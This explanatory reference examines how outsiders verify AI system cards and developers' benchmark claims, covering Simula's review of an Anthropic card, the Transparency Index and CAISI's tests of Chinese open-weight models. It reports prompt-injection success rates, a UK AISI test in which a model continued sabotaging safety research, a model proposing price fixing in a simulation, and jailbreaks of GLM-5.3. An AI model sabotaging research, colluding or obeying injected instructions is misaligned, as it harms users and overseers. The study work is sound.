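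A shared template could make it easier to tailor cards to different readers while keeping them comparable. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposes that the US standards agency NIST write one for policymakers, which each government agency could then adapt. It would cover a model's purpose, data, performance, limitations and likely effects on society, and how the model compares with similar ones from other countries.

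The foreign comparison would probably interest a defence ministry most, but it would be the hardest part to complete honestly, because the developer would be judging its competitors, often from scores that are not comparable. A foreign government would have particular reason to doubt an answer that favoured the developer.

Separate documents also create more opportunities for contradictions. Meta had already found with its early system cards that simplifying an explanation can easily introduce errors. Reuel and colleagues reduce this risk by generating both views from the same data, so a corrected score changes in both places.

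### What a summary leaves out

Brooks and colleagues illustrate their proposal by rewriting part of Meta's card for its language model Llama 3.1. Meta had reported about 15 trillion tokens of training data from public sources, with a cutoff of December 2023, and over 25 million artificial examples for later training. In the rewrite, they leave out both quantities and explain that the data came from the internet before December 2023 and that Meta also used human feedback and computer-generated examples.

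Leaving out the figure of 15 trillion training tokens matters little to an official who wants a general idea of how the model works, but more to an intelligence analyst. The computing power needed to train a model depends roughly on its size multiplied by the amount of training data, so the analyst could use the figure to check whether Meta's account was consistent with the hardware the company was known to own.

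Policymakers can also understand a plainly worded warning and still badly underestimate the problem. Brooks and colleagues describe the card for a popular image model trained on data from the non-profit LAION. The card warned that the data could lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". It did not mention that a 2023 study had found child sexual abuse material in LAION data, or that LAION's filter had correctly tagged only four of 12 harmful items in a trial.

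The invented warship classifier from the start of this reference shows why a claim is hard to check without the test conditions. A summary might give only the overall miss rate of 12.5%, while the full results imply a rate of 3% for clear, sharp images and 31% for cloudy, coarse ones. A foreign navy that tested the classifier on only one of these types would get a result far from 12.5%. With only the summary, it could not tell whether the developer had lied or had tested a different mix of images.

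A slightly longer summary would solve most of this problem: "It misses 12.5% of warships in an equal mix of clear, cloudy, sharp and coarse images, and 31% in images that are both cloudy and coarse." A non-specialist can still read that, and an outsider with access to the classifier can test it. Including the few conditions that most affect the result therefore makes a summary checkable with little loss of readability.

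The larger risk is that the author selects the wrong conditions, or selects them to mislead. A developer could write a short, clear and accurate summary of only its most favourable tests. A template that always includes the worst result as well as the average would make this harder. Citing the page of the full card that supports each claim would also make it harder, because a specialist could then check a few claims for the official.

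### Readers missing from these studies

Brooks and colleagues want a policy card to give officials enough understanding to ask follow-up questions. That is a sensible aim for American officials, who can call an American company. But a Chinese official may have nobody to ask, or may not want to reveal what worries their government, so a summary for that reader would have to include the important conditions from the start.

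The studies offer little evidence about readers outside North America. Bogucka and colleagues recruited only people living in the United States for their experiment, to make sure that participants understood the English text. When designing the card, they consulted 12 people in Britain, Germany, Belgium and Portugal, removed icons, and chose warning colours that work across cultures, but they did not test the finished card abroad. Everyone Hardy and colleagues interviewed was in the United States, as were 16 of the 19 people in the study by Kawakami and colleagues. Most of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed were in North America.

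None of these four studies specifically recruited diplomats or military staff, or reported results for people who cannot read English. Diplomats took part in the research on biological weapons declarations, many of which are not translated, but those declarations are a very different kind of document.

Military readers may use a card differently from the participants in the supermarket experiment, who had no particular reason to distrust the card's author. An officer assessing a rival's model would want to know what it could do without its safeguards. The officer might also assume the worst about anything a summary left out, so shortening a card could make it less reassuring.

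Short documents cost less to translate, which is a clear advantage for foreign readers. A 500-word summary is about a sixtieth the length of the average system card in the Free Systems collection. But a translator can easily lose a qualification such as "without safeguards", and a reader with only the summary would have no way to notice.

In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give officials from several countries the same card in their own languages, but leave an important condition out of some copies. They could measure whether the officials noticed the omission and whether it changed their assessment of the threat.

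## Reviews of the documents alone: Norway's report and the Transparency Index

In the summer of 2026, researchers in Norway reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without access to either model. A US export order had barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic had complied by shutting them down for everyone. Unlike most participants in the reader studies, the reviewers were specialists looking for weaknesses in the document.

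The reviewers work at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula. The centre aims to advise the authorities on issues important to national security, according to Simula's *CAISS*. Simula's *CAISS reports* lists the full review, *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, and its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the main findings. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They wanted to judge how openly Anthropic reported its results and how far outsiders could verify them. They did not set out to judge how safe the models were.

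Anthropic published the card on 9 June 2026. It has 319 pages, including 119 on alignment and 56 on capabilities, but the executive summary is only two pages long. Many readers will read only the summary, so it matters what Anthropic put in it.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Simula reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or private evaluation methods. Others need a very large computing budget or settings that the public interface does not offer.

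| Result for Mythos 5 | Obstacle to repeating it |
|---|---|
| 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools | Some questions run past the public interface's one-hour limit |
| 79.4% on the longest GraphWalks searches, which involve tracing links through a huge network | The problems are too long for the public interface |
| 55.0% on RiemannBench, a set of research-level mathematics problems | The company that wrote the 25 problems keeps them private |
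| 88.0% on BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts online | Anthropic allowed up to 10 million tokens |
| 54.9% on SWE-bench Multimodal, a programming test with images | Anthropic used its own test software |

Anthropic states in the card that outsiders cannot reproduce the first two results through the public interface. But the 59.0% also appears in a summary table beside rivals' scores, 13 pages before that warning. Even without these obstacles, few outsiders could have repeated the tests, because only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5.

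Outside organisations measured some of the other scores. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran its own benchmark on Fable 5, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a physics benchmark on Mythos 5. Readers therefore do not have to rely only on Anthropic for these results, although they cannot repeat Cursor's test, which uses tasks from Cursor's staff and customers.

Reviewers can also use the documents to check whether a comparison between models is fair. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that most of the programming scores in a table in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 are not comparable, because developers ran the test differently. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic generally took rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, but on one programming test it ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself. It got 83%, while the organisation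 that maintains the leaderboard got 81% with the same test software and reasoning setting, so a lead of a point or two over a rival may mean very little.

### Regressions and reassuring headlines

Simula's more serious charge is that Anthropic reported safety regressions, meaning worse results than its older models, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The reviewers considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They identified three regressions, in prompt injection, safety research and conversations about self-harm. The card supports the charge to a different extent in each case.

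Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. Anthropic opens its section on prompt injection by calling the Mythos models its most resilient so far and Fable 5 its most robust generally available model. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

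| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, chance that at least one of 100 tries works | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Adaptive attacks on programming agents | 0.45% | 0% | 7.03% |
| Adaptive attacks on agents operating a computer | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Attacks through a web browser, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Attacks through a web browser, safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
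| Attacks through a web browser, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

In the executive summary, Anthropic mentions the results in the first three rows but omits the browser results. With the safeguards then in use, browser attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, which was already available to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so for browsing, this result contradicts the claim that Fable 5 was the most robust model available to the public. Anthropic warns in the card that tests using known attacks can give "a false sense of security", but it highlights the result of such a test in the summary. It did report every figure in the table and planned to introduce the updated safeguards.

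Simula writes that UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. UK AISI had asked models to act as research assistants on AI safety projects. In some tests, UK AISI gave the model an invented record in which it had already begun to sabotage the project, and observed whether it continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

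Without the invented record, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. Simula's summary leaves out this condition, so its readers could easily conclude that the model sabotages research of its own accord. UK AISI was unsure what the result implied for real use, but called the increase noteworthy. A model that had started to misbehave for some other reason, such as misunderstanding a user, might be more likely to continue.

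Anthropic quoted UK AISI's conclusions at length in the card, about 130 pages in. It also mentioned the result in its list of key alignment findings, adding that it did not consider the behaviour completely new or actively dangerous. But the executive summary omits the result. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That statement was about Anthropic's own automated assessment, so it does not conflict with UK AISI's result, but anyone who read only the announcement would not have learned of the increase.

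Simula's summary does not mention another unfavourable outside result in the card. Andon Labs, a testing company, had models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation and told them that only the most profitable would keep operating. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Andon Labs described its behaviour as a partial regression from Opus 4.8. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

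The charge is weakest for self-harm, because Anthropic reported that regression in the executive summary. In longer conversations about self-harm, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time and Mythos Preview 70%. The margins of error were 14 and 13 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap, although Anthropic's policy experts also judged the new model slightly weaker. Fable 5 reached 96% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. Other companies that build products on the model have to write comparable instructions themselves.

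Anthropic also wrote in the executive summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it was much less sure than before that the model fell below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The card supports Simula's complaint about framing for prompt injection and partly for safety research, but it does not suggest that Anthropic routinely kept bad results out of the summary.

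### A safeguard that users could not see

Simula also criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic explained in the first version of the card that it was limiting Fable 5's usefulness for developing advanced language models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

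Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic fixed the mistake within 48 hours after a massive negative reaction. The card's list of changes confirms that by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with one that switches to an Opus model, and its apps tell the user about the switch. Simula's criticism is therefore accurate for the first version of the card, but its summary does not mention the replacement.

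In this case, the document revealed that Fable 5 had been deliberately weakened, which testers might never have discovered by querying the model. A foreign laboratory testing how well Fable 5 could help build another language model would have measured the weakened version, and would probably have concluded that the model was less capable than it was.

### Where Anthropic did better than its rivals

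Simula found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, meaning test material in a model's training data. For instance, Anthropic says in the card that it used mathematics problems from March and April 2026 to avoid overlap with the training data. For Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites known to discuss the questions, and it marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on such a site.

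The reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. The section on SWE-bench, a group of programming tests, may be an example. For its check on whether the model had memorised answers, Anthropic refers readers to the card for a different model, Mythos Preview. Such omissions are hard to see without the older cards.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. The review found many of the same problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards, including safety regressions in the documentation for GPT-5.5. A foreign government should therefore be wary of treating a vague or flattering card as a sign that its developer has something unusual to hide.

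### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Norwegian reviewers examined one card in depth. Other researchers use a fixed checklist, which makes missing information easier to spot and companies easier to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk.

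The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more subjects. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the resources that went into a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its distribution, use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of an adequate answer. For instance, one indicator requires a company to disclose its top five sources of licensed training data. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

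The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not, so the researchers gathered the information themselves and used an AI agent to search for documents they might have missed. They then discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify their answers or disclose more.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
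| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, plus several that OpenAI did not. This is consistent with the Norwegian reviewers' view that Anthropic disclosed more than its rivals on some subjects.

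Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed much more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, a problem known as contamination. The Norwegian reviewers praised Anthropic on contamination because it did better than its rivals, but it may still have disclosed too little.

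Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. DeepSeek received 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. A rival government cannot tell from a model's weights what data and computing power its developer used. American companies scored higher on average, though xAI and Midjourney were exceptions.

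### Why the average fell

The fall from 58 to 41 may overstate any decline in openness because the researchers had changed what they measured. They dropped or merged some indicators, added new ones, and raised the standard for several others. Suppose a company satisfied 60 indicators in 2024, and the researchers then tightened 15 of them. If the company's existing disclosures met the new standard on only five of the 15, its score would fall to 50 even though it had published the same information.

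The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for about eight points of the 17-point fall.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. This matters because the 2024 reports had disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by five points. The tougher indicators, the missing report and a real loss of openness could each have contributed to that drop.

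Some companies did become less open. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing the same disclosure in both years is more reliable evidence of a decline than comparing total scores. Changes in the indicators are also unlikely to fully explain drops as large as Meta's 29 points and Mistral's 37.

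The latest edition on the index's website is from December 2025, so its scores predate both the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card and xAI's first extensive card. xAI might now score higher than 14.

### Detecting a false figure

A careful reader can catch a developer that falsifies one figure without adjusting the others. The invented warship classifier missed 31% of warships in images that were both cloudy and coarse, and 12.5% overall. If its developer had changed only the 31% to 11%, a reader could have calculated that the overall rate should be 7.5%, not the reported 12.5%. If the developer had also changed the overall rate to 7.5%, the rate under cloud from 20% to 10%, and the rate in coarse images from 19% to 9%, the figures would all have been consistent, and nobody could have detected the falsehood from the card.

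The Transparency Index does not protect against this, because it awards points for disclosing information, whether or not it is true. A company could publish detailed false figures and outscore an honest company that published nothing. IBM's score of 95 shows that it disclosed a great deal, but not that its disclosures are accurate.

On 25 June, Anthropic corrected two errors in its card, only one of which readers could have found. The executive summary had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the body of the card described it as "very low". Any attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch, but not known which description Anthropic intended. The card had also described a change in how Anthropic graded a computer-aided design test, but the published scores came from runs made without that change. Readers had no way to discover this error during the 16 days before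 it was corrected.

Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal records could have caught the grading error. Anthropic tried a form of internal review for another part of the card. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many of its staff's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was misleading. The model's review described the draft as fair and accurate, but added that the section did not explain that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too positive, given the concerns the model had listed with it. A foreign government would have even less reason to rely on the review, since Anthropic made the reviewer and decided what it could read.

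Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot solve this problem, because many important details are confidential and often should be. Simula's *State of AI in Norway*, published in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about system cards. It advises against treating them as independent assurance of safety and recommends that organisations with high-risk uses run their own tests.

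For the same report, the centre tested 21 language models itself. One model played a user who kept rephrasing requests and insisting on false claims, and a second model scored the replies. Under sustained pressure, even the strongest open-weight model failed critically in about one in five responses. In the hardest medical cases, when the user confidently insisted on something false, 85% to 92% of responses were critical failures. The models often gave a correct answer at first, then abandoned it, so a test that stopped after one question would have missed these failures.

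## The American test of DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, tested V4 Pro (here called V4), the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had just released V4 as an open-weight model, so CAISI could test it on cloud servers without the company's permission. CAISI published its results on 1 May and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own scores put V4 level with models only about two months old.

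The claim came from a company with customers to win, and the check from a government competing with China, so both deserve scrutiny.

### What DeepSeek claimed

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI derived the two-month figure from the age of those two models.

DeepSeek's own conclusion was more modest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire writes that the company put V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading models, which he considered broadly consistent with existing estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differed from CAISI's by two to five months rather than six, although a reader who saw only DeepSeek's charts could easily have thought V4 was closer to the leading models than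 the company said. CAISI's evaluation did not mention DeepSeek's estimate.

### Running a rival's model

CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. DeepSeek could not refuse access, supply a weaker version or see which questions CAISI asked. By contrast, UK AISI could test only the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave it.

Testers who run a model themselves can make mistakes that lower its scores. To rule this out, CAISI repeated one of the tests in DeepSeek's report, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. A much lower score could have meant either that DeepSeek had misreported its result or that CAISI's set-up was faulty.

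CAISI also committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. Without such a commitment, a tester could make almost any model look weak by running 20 benchmarks and publishing only the nine worst results.

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 test set "semi-private", which means a few third parties may have seen the tasks. Private tests are useful because a model may have memorised the answers to public ones during training.

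The table gives the percentage each model scored. The first three benchmarks did not appear in DeepSeek's report.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
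| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Overall rating** | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. On the first three, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. V4 is therefore about level with Opus 4.6 in CAISI's own results if one leaves out the three tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4's score on one of those three, the hacking challenges, is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

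### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks into one rating, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on its ability minus the difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI calculated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The method can therefore compare models that were not all given the same tests.

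The ratings are easiest to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task has odds of four to one. In CAISI's evaluation of V4, every additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5's rating of 1260 is 460 points above V4's 800, so its odds of solving any given task are about 12 times V4's. CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4's.

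GPT-5.5's advantage depends on how hard the task is. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 60% chance. If V4's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is about 93%, and if V4's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is about 99%. GPT-5.5 therefore does not solve 12 times as many tasks as V4. The two models differ little on easy tasks, which helps explain why their mathematics scores are so close.

CAISI then compared V4's rating with those of older American models. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. An official can understand "eight months behind" without knowing what any of the benchmarks measure, but it only compares V4 with other models.

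V4 rated 199 points lower than Opus 4.6, with margins of error of plus or minus 28 points for V4 and 27 for Opus 4.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But these margins do not account for the choice of tests. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, so the one hacking benchmark counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined. Someone who cared mostly about science and mathematics could reasonably weight the fields differently and find a shorter lag.

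### False scores and favourable selection

Inventing scores leaves different evidence from publishing only favourable ones. If DeepSeek had invented a score, an outsider repeating the test with the same settings should get a lower one. If DeepSeek had published only the tests on which V4 did well, the outsider should get similar scores on those tests and lower scores on others.

CAISI's results fit the second pattern. The evaluation contains no evidence that DeepSeek falsified a score, and the one result that CAISI set out to reproduce was accurate. One result is too small a sample to establish that every figure in DeepSeek's report is right. A modest mismatch on another benchmark would not have proved dishonesty. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and limits on how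 much text the model can process.

It is less clear that DeepSeek chose its tests to mislead. It had to leave out PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private. Some of the public benchmark questions may also have been in V4's training data, or V4 may be better at science and mathematics than at long practical tasks.

V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and by 16 on PortBench, a non-public one. The gap could be wider on PortBench because V4 had memorised answers to the public questions, or because PortBench is harder and tests a somewhat different skill. CAISI could investigate memorisation by writing new questions that closely match the public ones, but it would need DeepSeek's internal records to find out whether the company had run other tests and left out the bad results.

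### Is CAISI a fair judge?

A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality, because CAISI has its own reasons to find that Chinese models are behind. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI and as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

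The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured American models. CAISI developed two of the three on which V4 did worst. Choosing benchmarks in advance stops a tester from dropping results it dislikes, but it doesn't prevent a biased selection. Readers also cannot verify that CAISI chose the set beforehand, which it could have made possible by publishing a hash of the list before testing, as Anthropic did for software flaws it had not disclosed.

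CAISI also published findings that favored DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It found that V4 cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. Across the seven benchmarks, V4's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. In 2025, CAISI had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time.

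DeepSeek can also check much of CAISI's work. By July CAISI described seven of the nine benchmarks as public, so DeepSeek, or a government that trusts neither side, could run them on V4 and dispute the scores. The American models' scores are harder to reproduce, because in its July capability tests CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, and the public cannot get those versions.

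The best evidence against the charge of bias is a similar result from another evaluator. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated company network that UK AISI also used for Mythos Preview, V4 got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyberattacks even when new. UK AISI gave the network result less weight because it came from fewer tests. It also thought its methods probably underestimated open-weight models slightly.

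Britain is a close American partner, so its agreement would carry less weight in Beijing than a result from a neutral country. Still, both institutes' results make a lag of only two months in cyber capability unlikely. CAISI's overall figure of eight months is less certain, because it depends on which other subjects one includes and how one weights them.

### Z.ai's models

CAISI soon used the same approach on a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model released in June. CAISI again downloaded the weights, and it reproduced two of the developer's scores. It also used a standard instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics tests. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the instruction, so a tester who wanted to embarrass Z.ai could have left it out.

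The report places Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's findings, which helps non-specialists see where they differ. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that it probably was. Z.ai also placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6.

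Z.ai had published no benchmark results for cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to prompt injection, so there were no claims to check on these subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. A foreign government that had only Z.ai's account would not have known about these findings.

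CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. That gap was two months smaller than the one CAISI had found for V4, but some of the apparent progress may come from a change of tests. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, out of the July results and added a benchmark for developing exploits. On seven of the eight benchmarks that both models took, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. On the eighth, a set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 an estimated 32%.

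CAISI and UK AISI found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, harder to test because they published their results before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. They based their rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models.

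Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that CAISI published an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model in that field.

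Fasano and colleagues published their own tests on Anthropic's website. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it benefits from the finding that an open-weight rival is unsafe. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

Several others have tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October in which the model was more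 than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models.

| Model | CAISI's assessment | Other estimates of the lag on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | About eight months behind overall | UK AISI: five months on short tasks, more on a simulated network |
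| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber | UK AISI: four to seven months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Most cyber-capable open-weight model | Barry: six to seven months |

Z.ai reported more about GLM-5.3 than about GLM-5.2. Its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), includes the exploit benchmark that CAISI had used in July, along with the test settings. Z.ai counted a capability as achieved if the model showed it in any of three versions of a task, which can produce a higher score than using one version. An official should therefore check how CAISI scored the benchmark before treating a gap between Z.ai's figures and CAISI's as a sign of dishonesty.

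### What open weights leave unchecked

Outsiders can use V4's weights to measure what the model does, but not to reconstruct how DeepSeek made it. American officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China. McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations article that DeepSeek identified the training chips in its paper on the earlier V3 model but not in its report on V4. An inspector would need purchase records or access to the data centre to determine whether the officials are right.

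The White House and leading American developers have also accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of illicit distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers from different models are weak evidence of distillation, because the public web contains a lot of text from American models, which a developer could collect unintentionally. The training data and the American companies' records of who used their models would be much stronger evidence.

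Results from testing the weights may also not apply to the developer's own app, which may have extra filters or run a different version of the model. CAISI did not use DeepSeek's or Z.ai's online services and warned that tests of those services could give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI's estimates of the gap also cover only publicly released models. DeepSeek may have a stronger model that it has not released, and the Chinese military could train V4 further on secret data without any foreigner seeing the result. An American defence planner can therefore treat V4 only as a minimum for what China can do.

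This kind of verification also creates a security risk. UK AISI notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. A developer that lets a rival government check a model this way also makes the model available to criminals, and the risk grows with the model's ability to do harm. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so the Chinese government cannot test GPT-5.5 the way CAISI tested V4.

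## Who may test a closed model: Washington, London and Brussels

CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 and test it without permission, but outsiders can test a closed model only if its developer lets them. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could block foreigners' access even when the developer was willing to grant it.

Washington, London and Brussels sought access to the same few American models that year. The American government used voluntary agreements and, in one case, an export order. Britain depended on the developers' goodwill. The European Union had a legal right of access, but its cybersecurity agency still waited months for a model. None of these arrangements lets a rival such as China examine an American closed model.

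### A voluntary preview for Washington

CAISI tests closed American models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none.

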